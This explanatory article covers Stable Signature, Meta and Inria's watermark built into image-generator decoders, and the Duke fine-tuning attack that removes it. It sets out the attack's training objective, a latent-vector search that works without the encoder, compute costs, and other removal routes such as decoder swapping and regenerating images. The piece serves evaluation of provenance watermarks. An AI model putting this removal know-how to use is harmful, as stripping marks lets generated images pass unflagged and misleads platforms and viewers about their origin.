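# "Stable Signature is Unstable" and the removal of watermarks built into image models

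## What is Stable Signature, and why was the watermark put inside the model?

Stable Signature is a method for putting an invisible watermark in every picture that an AI image generator produces. Researchers at Meta AI and the French research institute Inria published it in 2023. The watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that people overlook but software can read. It encodes a signature, a fixed string of 48 bits that identifies the model or one customer's copy of it. Watermarks had usually been added after a picture was made. The Meta and Inria team instead adjusted the generator's weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, so that it produces pictures with the watermark already in them. They had open-weight models in mind, whose weights anyone can download and change. In May 2024, a group at Duke University showed that further training removes the watermark with little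 visible loss of quality.

The alternative to a watermark is forensics, which looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *The Stable Signature*, wrote that the best forensic detector they knew of caught about half of generated images while wrongly flagging about one ordinary image in a hundred. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, that means about ten million false alarms. Forensics also cannot tell apart two versions of the same model, which a deliberate mark can.

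### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Stable Signature applies to latent diffusion models, which include the open-weight generator Stable Diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and some needed about five days on a single high-end GPU to produce 50,000 images. A latent diffusion model does most of its work on a latent vector, a compressed representation of the image, and converts it to pixels only at the end.

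Such a model has three main parts. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector. In the version that Stable Signature uses, it shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The decoder turns a latent vector back into an image, and developers train it together with the encoder until its output nearly matches the original. They then train the denoising network by mixing a known amount of random noise into latent vectors, and the network learns to estimate the noise so that a program can subtract it.

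To generate a picture from text, the program starts with a latent vector of pure noise. The denoising network removes the noise over several dozen steps, guided by the text prompt. The decoder then turns the finished latent vector into an image in a single pass. The encoder isn't used in this process, but it is used in training and in editing existing photographs.

The denoising network therefore determines what the picture contains, and the decoder renders it. Developers can also train one encoder and decoder and reuse them with many denoising networks, as Rombach and colleagues pointed out. The decoder produces the final picture whatever the prompt or denoising network.

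### Three places for a watermark

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a watermark partly by where the signal enters. The signal can be added to the finished pixels, the starting noise, or the model's weights.

A separate program adds a post-hoc watermark by slightly altering the pixels of a finished image. The original release of Stable Diffusion included one, but a user could switch it off by commenting out one line of the source code. A blog post that accompanied the research, Meta AI's *Stable Signature* (2023), cited an estimate that people had already made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories.

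More subtly, a watermark can be put in the starting noise. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) choose the initial noise so that its Fourier transform, which describes the noise in terms of frequencies, contains a pattern of rings. The pattern shapes the whole image without appearing anywhere in it. To check a picture, the owner runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the noise, then looks for the rings. The mark holds up well under editing. Averaged over a range of edits, Wen and colleagues detected 69% of the marked images while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones, compared with 9% detection for a post-hoc mark of the kind built into Stable Diffusion.

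That robustness doesn't help once the code is public, because a user can draw ordinary random noise instead. Wen and colleagues assume that the owner keeps the model on a server, sells access through an API, and keeps the marking algorithm private. Post-hoc marks have the same weakness, because they also depend on a step that users can skip when they run the model on their own machines.

The remaining option is to put the watermark in the model's weights. The same weights then produce both the image and the watermark, so it can't be removed by deleting a line of code. Earlier researchers had tried this by marking all the training images, which required a new training run for each new message, or by building the mark into the training of generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. Fernandez and colleagues considered both methods impractical for large models, citing a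 cost of about $600,000 to train Stable Diffusion. They proposed changing only the decoder of the trained model.

The argument for putting the watermark inside the model applies almost entirely to models that are publicly released. Fernandez later wrote in a thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), that a post-hoc watermark may be better for a model that its developer does not expect to release, because one marking program can serve many models and nobody has to re-evaluate each model's image quality.

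### Training the mark into the decoder

The work has two stages. In the first, which doesn't involve the image generator, the team trained the watermark extractor, the network that will later read the bits. They trained it alongside a temporary marking network, following an earlier method called HiDDeN. The marking network added a faint pattern encoding a random 48-bit message to a photograph. The program then randomly cropped, resized or compressed the result, and the extractor tried to recover the message. Training adjusted both networks to make that recovery more accurate. The team discarded the marking network afterwards. Nobody would see the images it marked, so the pattern didn't need to be hard to notice, and the team could train the network mainly to make the message recoverable.

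The extractor's training also accounts for most of the mark's resistance to editing. In a smaller test with 16-bit messages, an extractor trained without compressed images read only 50% of the bits correctly after strong JPEG compression, no better than guessing. An extractor trained on such edits read 90% correctly. The generator itself did not need to be trained on edited images.

In the second stage the developer picks a signature and fine-tunes the decoder, which means training an already trained network further on a small set of data. The extractor stays fixed. Each training image passes through the encoder to give a latent vector, and two decoders turn that vector back into a picture: the original one, and the copy that is learning the mark. The training pushes down the sum

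L = L_m + λ L_i

where L_m is the message loss. It grows as the bits that the extractor reads from the copy's picture depart from the signature. L_i is a perceptual loss, a penalty for differences in image features that people notice, and it compares the copy's picture with the original decoder's. The number λ sets how much the second penalty counts against the first. Lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.05 raised bit accuracy, the share of extracted bits that match the signature, from 85% to 94% on heavily edited images. It also made the pictures less faithful: their PSNR, a pixel-level measure of similarity in decibels, fell from 31.4 to 26.8.

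This stage needs fewer than 500 images and takes about a minute on one GPU. The first stage took about a day on eight GPUs, but a developer needs to run it only once and can reuse the extractor for any number of signatures.

The marked decoder learns to put its signal in textured areas, where changes are harder to see, and leaves smooth backgrounds nearly untouched, so a crop of plain blue sky carries no readable mark. At the standard setting, the marked pictures have a PSNR of about 30 dB against the unmarked ones, which is low for a watermark. Fernandez and colleagues argued that this hardly matters, because a user sees only the marked version and has nothing to compare it with. The FID, a measure of how far one set of images differs from another, barely changed.

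### Reading the mark

To test an image, the developer runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 bits match the signature. The test flags the image if the count reaches a threshold τ. This threshold must be below 48 because editing changes a few bits and some images are hard to mark. How low it can safely be depends on how often an unmarked image would reach it by chance.

For an unmarked image each extracted bit should behave like a fair coin, so about 24 of the 48 will match. The number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the false positive rate, the share of unmarked images that the test wrongly flags, is

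FPR(τ) = [C(48, τ) + C(48, τ+1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

where C(48, j) counts the ways to choose which j bits match. Take τ = 41, which allows up to seven wrong bits. There are 87,825,941 bit strings that agree with a given signature in at least 41 places, out of about 281 trillion possible strings. The chance is therefore about 3 in 10 million. Of a billion unmarked images a day, the test would flag some 300, where the forensic detector would flag ten million. Raising the threshold to 44 brings the rate below one in a billion.

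The calculation depends on the coin assumption, which the raw extractor violated badly. One of its bits came out as 1 on about 95% of unmarked images. The team added a correction that evens out the bits and reduces the links between them, but the most lopsided bit still came out as 1 on 68% of the images. They then ran the extractor on 1.4 million ordinary photographs, compared the outputs with ten random signatures and counted the false matches. Down to rates of about one in ten million, the formula agreed with the count or slightly overestimated it. The one-in-a-billion figures are extrapolated beyond that range.

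At that rate of one in a billion, Stable Signature detected 99% of unedited generated images in the 2023 experiments. It detected 84% after a crop that kept 10% of the picture, and 65% after a combination of a crop to half the area, a change in brightness and JPEG compression. These figures are averages over ten signatures with 1,000 images each. The team used an in-house model with 2.2 billion parameters, but its encoder and decoder were the ones open-source latent diffusion models use.

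Post-hoc watermarks, which are added to finished images, could survive editing as well as Stable Signature or better. Bit accuracy after the combined edits was 98% for the post-hoc method HiDDeN and 92% for Stable Signature, although HiDDeN's uncorrected bits do not support the same statistical guarantee. The main advantage of putting the watermark inside the model was therefore that users of open-weight models have no marking step to skip, rather than that the mark better survives cropping and compression.

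### Tracing individual users

Because the second stage takes only a minute, a developer could give each customer a decoder with its own signature. To trace an abusive image to a particular copy of the model, the developer would compare the extracted bits with every signature on file and pick the closest, if the match passes the threshold.

With N customers, an accidental match is roughly N times as likely, so the threshold has to rise. To keep the false positive rate below one in a million, Fernandez and colleagues needed 41 matching bits for one signature and 44 for a thousand. They fine-tuned 1,000 decoders, generated 100 images with each, and extrapolated to 100,000 users by adding signatures that belonged to nobody. At that scale they attributed 98% of unedited images and 40% of images after the combined edits to the right user, and none to the wrong one. They argued that even 40% might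 deter people, since someone who publishes three edited images would have about an 80% chance of being identified.

Two users might also average the weights of their copies. The team found that the bits on which their signatures agree survive averaging, while the rest become random. Two random signatures agree on about half their bits, so the averaged model would match each of them on about 36 of 48 bits, well short of the threshold. Fernandez and colleagues suggested that signatures designed to expose such collusion could do better, but left that for later work.

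*Stable Signature* also needs a separately trained decoder for each message, which *METR* (2024), a paper that proposes a rival watermark, calls infeasible for services with millions of users. If everyone downloads the same file of an open-weight model, all their images carry the same signature, which can identify only the model and not the person who used it.

### What Meta and Inria claimed about tampering

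In an October 2023 post, Meta AI said that Stable Signature "closes the potential for removing the watermark" by building it into the model. It also said that the watermark survives common ways of customising image models. It named DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, which teach a model a new subject such as the user's dog, and ControlNet, which gives finer control over the composition. All three act on the latent side of the model and leave the decoder unchanged.

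That second claim is true of an unmodified decoder, because the decoder itself adds the watermark. Changing the decoder for efficiency also did little harm. Storing its weights at four-bit precision left bit accuracy at 99%, and deleting 60% of them left it at 95%.

But all this concerns people who aren't trying to remove the watermark. Someone who wants pictures of a dog on a beach has no reason to retrain the decoder, but someone who wants to remove the watermark does, and an open-weight release includes the decoder. So the watermark's survival under ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that it would survive fine-tuning meant to remove it.

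The paper was more careful than the blog post and reported several ways to damage the mark. Anyone who obtains the extractor can use it to erase a signature from an image or forge one onto a real photograph, so the developer has to keep it private. Passing a marked image through the same type of encoder and decoder that the generator uses also removed the mark, at a PSNR above 29 dB. Fernandez and colleagues called it a strong assumption that an attacker would have access to these components, because the developer need not distribute the original generator. That assumption looks weaker when the encoder and decoder are already public, as they were in the paper's own experiments.

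They also tried fine-tuning aimed at removing the watermark, which they called model purification. The attacker takes the marked decoder, drops the message loss, and trains it only to reconstruct ordinary, unmarked images faithfully. The run plotted in the paper measured faithfulness pixel by pixel. Bit accuracy fell during training, but "artifacts start to appear during the purification", and the team concluded that it was difficult to remove much of the watermark without spoiling the images. This result shows only how much one attack damages the images, which is much less than the blog post promised. In 2025, Fernandez repeated the finding in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, but acknowledged in a footnote that the Duke group had since removed the watermark through more sophisticated fine-tuning, without much damage to the images.

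## How does the Duke attack remove the watermark?

The Duke attack trains the marked decoder further on ordinary photographs until its images no longer carry the signature. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model and wants images that look as good as before but that the developer's test does not flag. The attacker has the denoising network and the marked decoder, since both are needed to generate images, and some unmarked photographs, which are available from any public collection.

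The attacker doesn't have the extractor or know the signature, but the training uses neither. Keeping the extractor private, as Fernandez and colleagues advised, only stops the attacker from checking whether the attack has worked.

The attacker needs to change only the decoder. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model that the Duke team attacked, the denoising network has about ten times as many parameters as the decoder and would take far more computation to retrain. Once the decoder is altered, every later picture comes out unmarked, whereas an attacker who edited finished pictures instead would have to repeat the work for each one.

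The watermark is even easier to remove when the original, unmarked decoder is public, as it is for Stable Diffusion 2.1, because anyone could put it back. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper that Fernandez co-wrote, lists this kind of replacement as a weakness of marks in the decoder. The Duke attack therefore matters most when a developer has trained its own decoder and released only the marked version. The Duke researchers used Stable Diffusion as a stand-in for such a model.

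### Why training on photographs works against the mark

Suppose the attacker has a photograph x and the latent vector z that corresponds to it. Given z, the marked decoder draws something close to the photograph, but not identical to it:

D(z) = x + r + w

Here r is the ordinary error of reconstruction, since no decoder recovers a photograph perfectly, and w is the watermark pattern. The attacker now trains the decoder to draw x itself. If the penalty is the squared difference between pixels, it comes to

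‖r + w‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 r·w + ‖w‖²

If the watermark pattern is unrelated to the reconstruction error, the middle term averages out to roughly zero, and the mark adds ‖w‖² to the penalty. This addition isn't negligible, because a PSNR of 30 dB, the typical gap between marked and unmarked pictures, corresponds to a difference of about 8 brightness levels out of 255 at a typical pixel. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking w.

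When Meta and Inria trained the mark into the decoder, the message loss made the decoder keep the pattern even though it reduced image fidelity. The attacker trains the decoder without a message loss, so nothing counters the pixel penalty, which pushes the decoder to drop the mark.

The attacker wants unmarked generated images, though, and has trained the decoder only on photographs. The training also works for generated images because the same decoder weights handle both. Developers train the denoising network to produce latent vectors like those the encoder makes from real images, so the decoder receives similar inputs. The signature is also the same in every picture, so a correction that removes it from a varied set of photographs should remove it from most other pictures too.

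### Where the latent vectors come from

The attacker needs photographs paired with their latent vectors. These pairs are easier to get if the developer has published the encoder.

Hu and colleagues get a latent vector for each photograph by passing it through Stable Diffusion's encoder, which is public. In principle the right vector is the one that the denoising network would have produced when generating that exact photograph, but the attacker can't compute it without knowing which prompt would have led there. The encoder's output is a good substitute, for the same reason that the attack carries over to generated images.

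A developer could also withhold the encoder, since generating pictures from text doesn't require it. The attacker could then train a replacement, but Hu and colleagues judged that this would take too much data and computing power. Instead, they search for each photograph's latent vector separately, keeping the decoder's weights fixed. They start with a vector of random noise, then repeatedly decode it, compare the result with the photograph, and adjust the vector to bring the two closer together.

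A perceptual loss gives poor guidance at first, when the decoded noise looks nothing like the photograph. So the search starts by reducing the pixel error, which produces a rough version without fine detail, and then switches to a perceptual loss to recover the detail. Hu and colleagues also tried using either loss alone, or both together from the start, but the two-stage search gave reconstructions closer to the original photographs.

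This procedure looks for a latent vector from which the *marked* decoder will produce an *unmarked* photograph. If it succeeded perfectly, the pixel error would already be zero and the later training would have nothing to correct. Hu and colleagues accept the mismatch between the decoder's output and the photograph as an approximation, because marked and unmarked versions of a picture look almost the same. The search probably leaves most of the mark in place because its second stage uses Watson-VGG, the same perceptual loss that Fernandez and colleagues used to keep the mark unobtrusive, so cancelling the mark would barely improve the score. For the decoder training that follows, the Duke team switched to a different perceptual loss because they were concerned that reusing Watson-VGG could leave the training stuck.

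Withholding the encoder therefore slows the attack, from about a quarter of an hour on one GPU to about six days, but doesn't block it. The encoder finds an image's latent vector faster, but anyone who has the decoder's weights can also find it by testing a candidate vector and working out how to improve it. The developer can't withhold the decoder without making the model useless.

### The training objective

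Once the attacker has the pairs, the decoder D is trained to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the photographs:

MSE(D(z), x) + α P(D(z), x) + β log(1 − C(D(z)))

MSE is the mean squared error between the pixels of the reconstruction and the photograph. P is a perceptual loss. C is the output of a second network, a critic, which estimates the probability that a picture is a real photograph and not a reconstruction. α and β weight the last two terms.

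The pixel error is mainly there to remove the watermark, but used alone it also blurs the picture. Suppose the decoder has to draw fine black and white stripes, and the latent vector records that there are stripes but not which ones are black. Black is 0 and white is 1. If the decoder draws sharp stripes, it is right half the time and wrong at every pixel the other half, so the average squared error is 0.5. If it paints the area a uniform grey, every pixel is off by one half, and the squared error is always 0.25. Grey has the lower error, although people would prefer the stripes. The same happens with hair, grass and fabric, where a compressed representation can't specify every strand.

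The perceptual loss counteracts this. It compares the features that a trained image-recognition network finds in the two pictures, and a grey patch has very different features from a striped one. But it also penalizes the watermark less than the pixel error does. When Hu and colleagues raised α, the attack removed less of the watermark. Image quality improved at first, then declined slightly as the reconstructions' pixels began to diverge from those of the photographs.

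The critic also pushes the decoder to produce more realistic images. The two train together: the critic learns to tell reconstructions from photographs, and the decoder learns to make reconstructions that the critic classifies as photographs. This helped most when the encoder was withheld and the estimated latent vectors were less accurate. In that case, a larger β improved both the removal and the image quality. With the encoder public, the reconstructions were already close to the photographs, and a larger β left the quality unchanged and eventually weakened the removal.

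Rombach and colleagues had already used a perceptual loss and a critic of this kind to train the encoder and decoder of their latent diffusion model, because pixel error alone gives blurry results. In effect, the attacker continues something like the decoder's original training for a little longer.

### Why model purification had failed

Model purification, the attack tested in the Stable Signature paper, also gets its latent vectors from the encoder. Fernandez and colleagues described it as relying mainly on the perceptual loss, but the run they reported used only pixel error. Pixel error is the first of the three terms in the Duke objective, and using it alone would be expected to remove fine detail along with the watermark.

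The Stable Signature paper's appendix compares penalties for training the mark into the decoder. Mean squared error gave blurry images and more visible artifacts, even though the PSNR was higher, while Watson-VGG gave the most pleasing pictures. The purification run used mean squared error, which the team already knew to be hard on image quality, so the damage it caused is weak evidence of what a better-designed attack would do.

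Fine-tuning a decoder on pixel error without a perceptual loss can blur its pictures, but doesn't always. When Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned the decoders of two image generators this way, using absolute rather than squared pixel differences, only one produced blurry pictures. Stable Diffusion's decoder seems prone to this blurring, since Hu and colleagues got a visibly blurred picture when they ran purification on it.

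When the encoder is public, the Duke attack is close to purification with a better objective. Both methods modify the same marked decoder, get latent vectors from the same source, and train on the same kind of images. The attack's larger advance is its search for latent vectors, which lets it work without the encoder.

*Stable Signature is Unstable* doesn't test purification with the perceptual loss alone, as the Stable Signature paper first described it. The Duke team's experiments with α suggest that this would have removed less of the mark, but an earlier attack on a different kind of generator gives some reason to think it might have been enough. In *PTW*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) worked with generative adversarial networks, which have no encoder, so they too searched for latent vectors that reproduced real photographs. They then fine-tuned the generator to match the photographs more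 closely, using only a perceptual loss. With 200 unmarked photographs, they cut the number of bits recoverable beyond chance from about 43 to 5 in one generator, while its FID rose only from 5.40 to 5.47. In a more advanced generator, the FID rose from 2.67 to 3.52.

Hu and colleagues call purification the only earlier attack that changes the model itself. That may be true of attacks on Stable Signature, but Lukas and Kerschbaum had already used the same basic strategy on other image generators. They concluded that watermarks of this type can't withstand an attacker who controls the weights.

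### Why a mark like this can be unlearned

Stable Signature adds its mark by making a small adjustment to a decoder that already works. This made the method attractive, because Fernandez and colleagues could add the mark in a minute, but it also makes the mark fragile. The developer's original weights, which produce equally good pictures without the mark, are close to the marked ones. The attacker doesn't know the original weights but doesn't need to recover them exactly. Any nearby weights that produce good unmarked pictures will do, and ordinary photographs are examples of what such a decoder should produce.

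The attacker can also remove the watermark without ruining the images, because the decoder doesn't need it to produce good ones. If image quality depended on the watermark, the attacker would have to choose between a marked model and a bad one. But Stable Signature trains the decoder to add the watermark with almost no loss of quality, so removing it causes just as little loss.

Fine-tuning can weaken a mark only if it changes the weights that carry it, which is why customising the denoising network leaves Stable Signature intact. When it does change those weights, it can weaken the mark even if the user has no hostile purpose. Rebuffi and colleagues put marks in the networks that produce the latent vectors in two models, then imitated a user adapting the model to a single subject with 50 unmarked images. Bit accuracy fell from about 99% in one model and 95% in the other to 82% and 76% under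 gentle fine-tuning. More aggressive fine-tuning reduced it to 70% and 65%, which is still above chance.

Further training can also weaken watermarks in language models. *OpenStamp* (2026) compares several watermarks built into the weights of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model, and reports that all of them became harder to detect as the model was trained further on ordinary web text. The paper's own watermark held up best. How much of a watermark survives depends on the watermarking method and on how hard the attacker trains. After the developer releases the weights, an attacker can keep training the model for as long as it still works.

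## How strong is the evidence that the attack works?

The evidence comes mainly from one experiment. Hu and colleagues marked the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a 48-bit signature, then attacked it using 4,000 photographs from each of three public datasets. They tried the attack with and without the encoder. They then used the altered decoder to generate images from 100 text prompts and measured how much of the signature the extractor could still read, how many images the detector missed, and how much the images differed from the marked model's.

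### The detector and the results

The detector in the Stable Signature paper flags an image when enough of its bits match the signature. The Duke detector also flags an image when too few match. An attacker who flipped every bit would get zero matches out of 48, which almost never happens with an unmarked image, so a very low count is as strong a sign of the watermark as a very high one. To evade this two-sided test, the attacker has to bring the count close to 24, the typical count for an unmarked image.

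Hu and colleagues set the threshold at a bit accuracy of 0.77, which makes sense as a rounding of 37/48. On that reading, the detector flags an image with 38 or more matching bits, or with 10 or fewer. If the bits of an unmarked image behave like fair coins, the false positive rate is

2 × [C(48, 38) + C(48, 39) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.00006

or about 6 in 100,000. On a platform that receives a billion unmarked images a day, that would mean some 60,000 false alarms, against about 300 for the threshold of 41 that Fernandez and colleagues used to keep the rate below one in a million. The Duke detector is therefore harder to evade than the original one. Any image that gets past a threshold of 38 also gets past one of 41, so the choice of threshold doesn't flatter the attack.

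In the main results, more than 94% of the altered model's images evaded this detector. Average bit accuracy was below 66%, compared with about 99% for unedited images in the original Stable Signature experiments. The FID between the altered model's images and the marked model's images was below 27.5.

Hu and colleagues mistakenly define the evasion rate as the share of images that the detector flags. The results only make sense if it is the share that the detector misses, as the name suggests. If each bit matched the signature 66% of the time, independently of the others, only about 3% of images would reach the 38 matches needed for detection, so the detector could hardly be flagging 94% of them.

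A hundred test images is a small sample but enough for this part of the claim. A measured rate of 94% is compatible with a true rate of about 88% to 97%, and a rate at either end of that range would be a serious problem for a developer.

### Comparison with other attacks

Hu and colleagues compared their attack with model purification, which blurred the pictures, and with five methods that edit finished images one at a time.

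Editing single images can remove this watermark. Lei, Gai and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Signature as a baseline for their own watermark in *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios*. Two compression programs based on neural networks reduced Stable Signature's bit accuracy to 53% and 59%. A third method, which adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model rebuild it, reduced it to 50%, which is chance. All three figures are lower than the 66% in the Duke experiment. But the comparison also has to account for damage to the picture. Fernandez and colleagues had found that most compression networks brought bit accuracy close to chance only when the PSNR fell below 26 dB.

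So the Duke attack's advantage over these methods is mostly that it saves computing time. On a single GPU, it took about 14 minutes with the encoder and about six days without it. Nearly all the extra time goes into searching for latent vectors, and because the search is separate for each photograph, an attacker with several GPUs could divide up the work. Once the attack is finished, an unmarked image takes no longer to generate than a marked one.

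Hu and colleagues put the break-even point at 809 images against the slowest of the five methods. For fewer images than that, editing them one by one takes less computing time than altering the decoder, and against the faster methods the break-even point is higher. Altering the decoder is therefore more useful to someone who produces images in bulk, or who plans to publish the altered decoder so that nobody else has to repeat the work, than to someone who wants one convincing fake.

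### How good are the altered images?

The evidence on image quality is weaker than the evidence on removal. The FID is computed by running every image through an image-recognition network, summarising each set of images by the mean and covariance of its features, and measuring the distance between the two summaries. The standard network produces 2,048 features, so the covariance has about two million separate entries, and 100 images are too few to estimate them reliably. A different hundred prompts could give a noticeably different FID.

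Small samples also tend to inflate the FID, so the figure is hard to compare with those in other papers. Rebuffi and colleagues used 50,000 generated images for each FID figure. One of their unmarked models scored 10.66 against a standard set of photographs, and adding a post-hoc watermark raised that by less than one point. The Duke attack was measured with a different sample size and different reference images, so the FID figures don't establish that it does dozens of times more damage than a watermark.

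Another problem is the choice of reference images. Hu and colleagues measured the distance to the marked model's images, which suits an attacker who wants pictures as good as before. But this distance doesn't show whether the pictures got better or worse, so a decoder that had lost some fine detail could get the same score as one whose pictures had become slightly cleaner. Removing the watermark also changes the images, so even a perfect removal probably wouldn't score zero.

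A more informative test would compare the altered decoder with the original unmarked one on many thousands of images, or measure which decoder's pictures people prefer. Without such a test, the claim that the attack does little visible damage to images rests on a rough measurement. The claim is still plausible because the training objective rewards faithful and realistic pictures, and Lukas and Kerschbaum had already removed watermarks from other image generators with only a small rise in FID.

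### One model, one watermark

The experiment tested one watermarking method in one model, and decoders differ in how they respond to fine-tuning. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same type of post-hoc watermark into two decoders, giving the message loss the same high weight in each. Average bit accuracy across a range of edits was 93% for one decoder and 71% for the other. If decoders differ this much in how readily they learn a watermark, they may also differ in how readily they lose one. The reasons for expecting the attack to work are general, but the figures of 94% and 66% were measured only on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

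The test also simulates a release in which only the marked decoder is public, although the unmarked decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 was public. This seems fair for testing removal, because the attacker's training never uses the unmarked decoder.

### Could the remaining signal still identify the model?

A bit accuracy of 66% means that about 32 of the 48 bits match, while about 24 would match by chance in an unmarked image. The detector misses an image with 32 matching bits, but some trace of the signature may remain in it. "Stable Signature is Unstable" does not test this possibility, and the calculation that follows is not from that paper.

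If the developer lowered the threshold to 32, the detector would catch about half of the altered images, but it would also flag about 1.5% of unmarked ones, or 15 million a day on the platform with a billion uploads. The forensic detector that Stable Signature was meant to improve on performs roughly as well.

The developer could do better with several images from the same source, such as ten pictures posted by one account. Ten images give 480 bits. At 66% accuracy, about 317 of them would match the signature, against 240 expected by chance. The standard deviation of the chance count is √(480 × ½ × ½), or about 11, so the excess is

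(317 − 240) / 11 ≈ 7 standard deviations

An excess that large would almost never happen by chance. The excess grows in proportion to the number of images, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so with enough images the developer could detect even a much fainter trace. If the attacker trained for longer and got bit accuracy down to 55%, the developer would need about a hundred images to reach the same seven standard deviations.

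All this assumes that the bits extracted from unmarked images are independent and unbiased, which is not quite true. Even after the team's correction, one bit was 1 on 68% of unmarked generated images. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez suggested that generated images differ from the photographs the team used for the correction. The large check of the false positive rate also used photographs, so it doesn't show how the extractor behaves on unmarked images from another generator.

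A slight bias in the extractor does little harm when the developer tests a single image against a high threshold, but when the developer pools many images, the bias adds up just as the watermark does. If this bias made unmarked images match a particular signature on 55% of bits, a hundred of them would look as suspicious as a hundred images from the altered decoder in the example above. Ten pictures of the same subject might also produce similar errors, and would then provide less independent evidence than 480 coin tosses.

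A developer who wanted to use this method would therefore need a control set of unmarked images from a similar generator, made from similar prompts and pooled in the same way. The control might show that part of the 66% did not come from the watermark. It would be easy to produce for Stable Diffusion 2.1, since the unmarked decoder is public. A developer who had released only a marked decoder could generate the control images privately.

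### Replications and the authors' reply

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the Duke experiment. The closest work is *When There Is No Decoder* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a different fine-tuning attack by researchers at Queen's University in Canada. Without access to the real extractor, they trained a substitute and then fine-tuned a marked Stable Diffusion model to embed a new message in place of the old one. Their method works best when the substitute resembles the real extractor. Bit accuracy fell to 68% with a substitute of the same depth, but only to 89% with one of half the depth.

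The results also varied with the length of the new message, and this pattern is less favourable to the attacker than the Duke results. The four lengths that lowered bit accuracy most, to between 65% and 71%, gave an FID between 42 and 57. Four longer messages gave much better images, with an FID between 13 and 16, but left bit accuracy between 73% and 77%. Wu and colleagues also tried to recover the signature by adding noise to each image several times and combining the extractor's outputs. This raised bit accuracy by about one percentage point when the new message had 48 bits.

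These experiments support the general claim that fine-tuning weakens the mark, but they don't confirm that it can do so while keeping the pictures intact, which is the more important half of the Duke result. They should also be counted only once, because an earlier paper from the same group, *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Li and Ni, 2024), describes the same fine-tuning approach, and its main figure of about 68% reappears in the later paper as the result for a 48-bit message.

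Lei and colleagues repeated the older purification attack on their own watermark and found, as Fernandez and colleagues had, that image quality fell along with bit accuracy. This is weak evidence against the Duke result, because they didn't use the Duke objective and their watermark works differently. They mark the starting noise and train the decoder to produce poor images when the marked noise is missing, whereas Stable Signature doesn't tie image quality to the mark.

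The closest thing to a reply from the Stable Signature team is a footnote in Fernandez's 2025 thesis, where he accepts the Duke result. His concession is some evidence that the attack works, since he is the method's lead author and had every reason to look for a flaw in the result, but he gave no new measurements.

Fernandez also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Rebuffi and colleagues, which doesn't cite or test the Duke attack. They recommend putting the mark in the decoder when a developer needs "stronger persistence against fine-tuning attacks". But their fine-tuning test changed only the networks that produce the latent vectors, whereas the Duke attack retrains the decoder.

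## Can a watermark in public weights show where an image came from?

A user can remove the watermark from an open-weight model's images by retraining the decoder, as the Duke team did, by replacing the decoder, or by processing the finished images. What anyone can conclude from finding or not finding a watermark depends on how easy these methods are.

### Swapping the decoder and processing the image

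Many models share the same encoder and decoder, so a compatible decoder without the watermark may already be public, even if the developer released only a watermarked copy with its own model. A user can swap in the unwatermarked decoder without any training.

An attacker can also process the finished image without changing the model, which works on post-hoc watermarks too. Andre Kassis and colleagues built a tool called UnMarker, which needs no knowledge of how a watermark works and no access to its detector. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, it succeeded more than half the time in tests that included Stable Signature and Google's SynthID. That headline is too strong for this success rate. An attacker who can't run the detector also can't tell which of the processed images still carry the mark. But other tools do better against Stable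 Signature. In tests by Lei and colleagues, rebuilding an image with a diffusion model reduced the watermark's bit accuracy to chance.

### Do later designs hold up better?

One response was to move the mark out of the decoder and into the denoising network, so that swapping the decoder doesn't remove it. AquaLoRA (2024) did this with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Rebuffi and colleagues describe its mark as "coverless", meaning that the pattern doesn't adapt to the picture. They built a coverless version of their own watermark for comparison. Its average bit accuracy across a range of edits was 92%, against 95% for a mark that adapts to the picture. These tests covered only edits to images, so they don't show how well AquaLoRA survives ordinary fine-tuning or deliberate removal.

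Zilan Wang and colleagues designed SleeperMark, also from 2024, to withstand ordinary fine-tuning, and they tested it against that. The model learns to produce the mark only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, which keeps the mark separate from subjects a user might later teach the model. A developer can use the trigger to check whether another service runs on its model. But images from ordinary prompts carry no mark, so SleeperMark can't help trace an image found online.

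DistSeal, which Rebuffi and colleagues at Meta introduced in January 2026, can put the mark in either the decoder or the generator, the network that produces the latent vectors. They first trained a marking network that alters latent vectors, along with an extractor that reads a 64-bit message from the final image. To mark the generator, they fine-tuned it on altered latent vectors until it produced similar ones. To mark the decoder, they trained it to turn an unaltered latent vector into the image that the altered one would have produced.

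This gives the decoder more guidance than Stable Signature's training, which teaches the mark through the extractor alone. After a crop, a change in brightness and JPEG compression, bit accuracy was 91% with DistSeal and 78% with Stable Signature's training method in the same decoder. These results don't show whether the mark would survive retraining. The marked pictures have a PSNR of about 31 dB against the unmarked ones, similar to Stable Signature's. If an attacker trained this decoder on ordinary photographs, the pixel penalty on the mark would therefore be about as strong as in the Duke attack.

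A watermark in the generator survives a decoder swap, but customising the generator can weaken it. Fine-tuning left bit accuracy between 65% and 82% in the earlier test, which covered a diffusion model and an autoregressive model (one that builds an image piece by piece).

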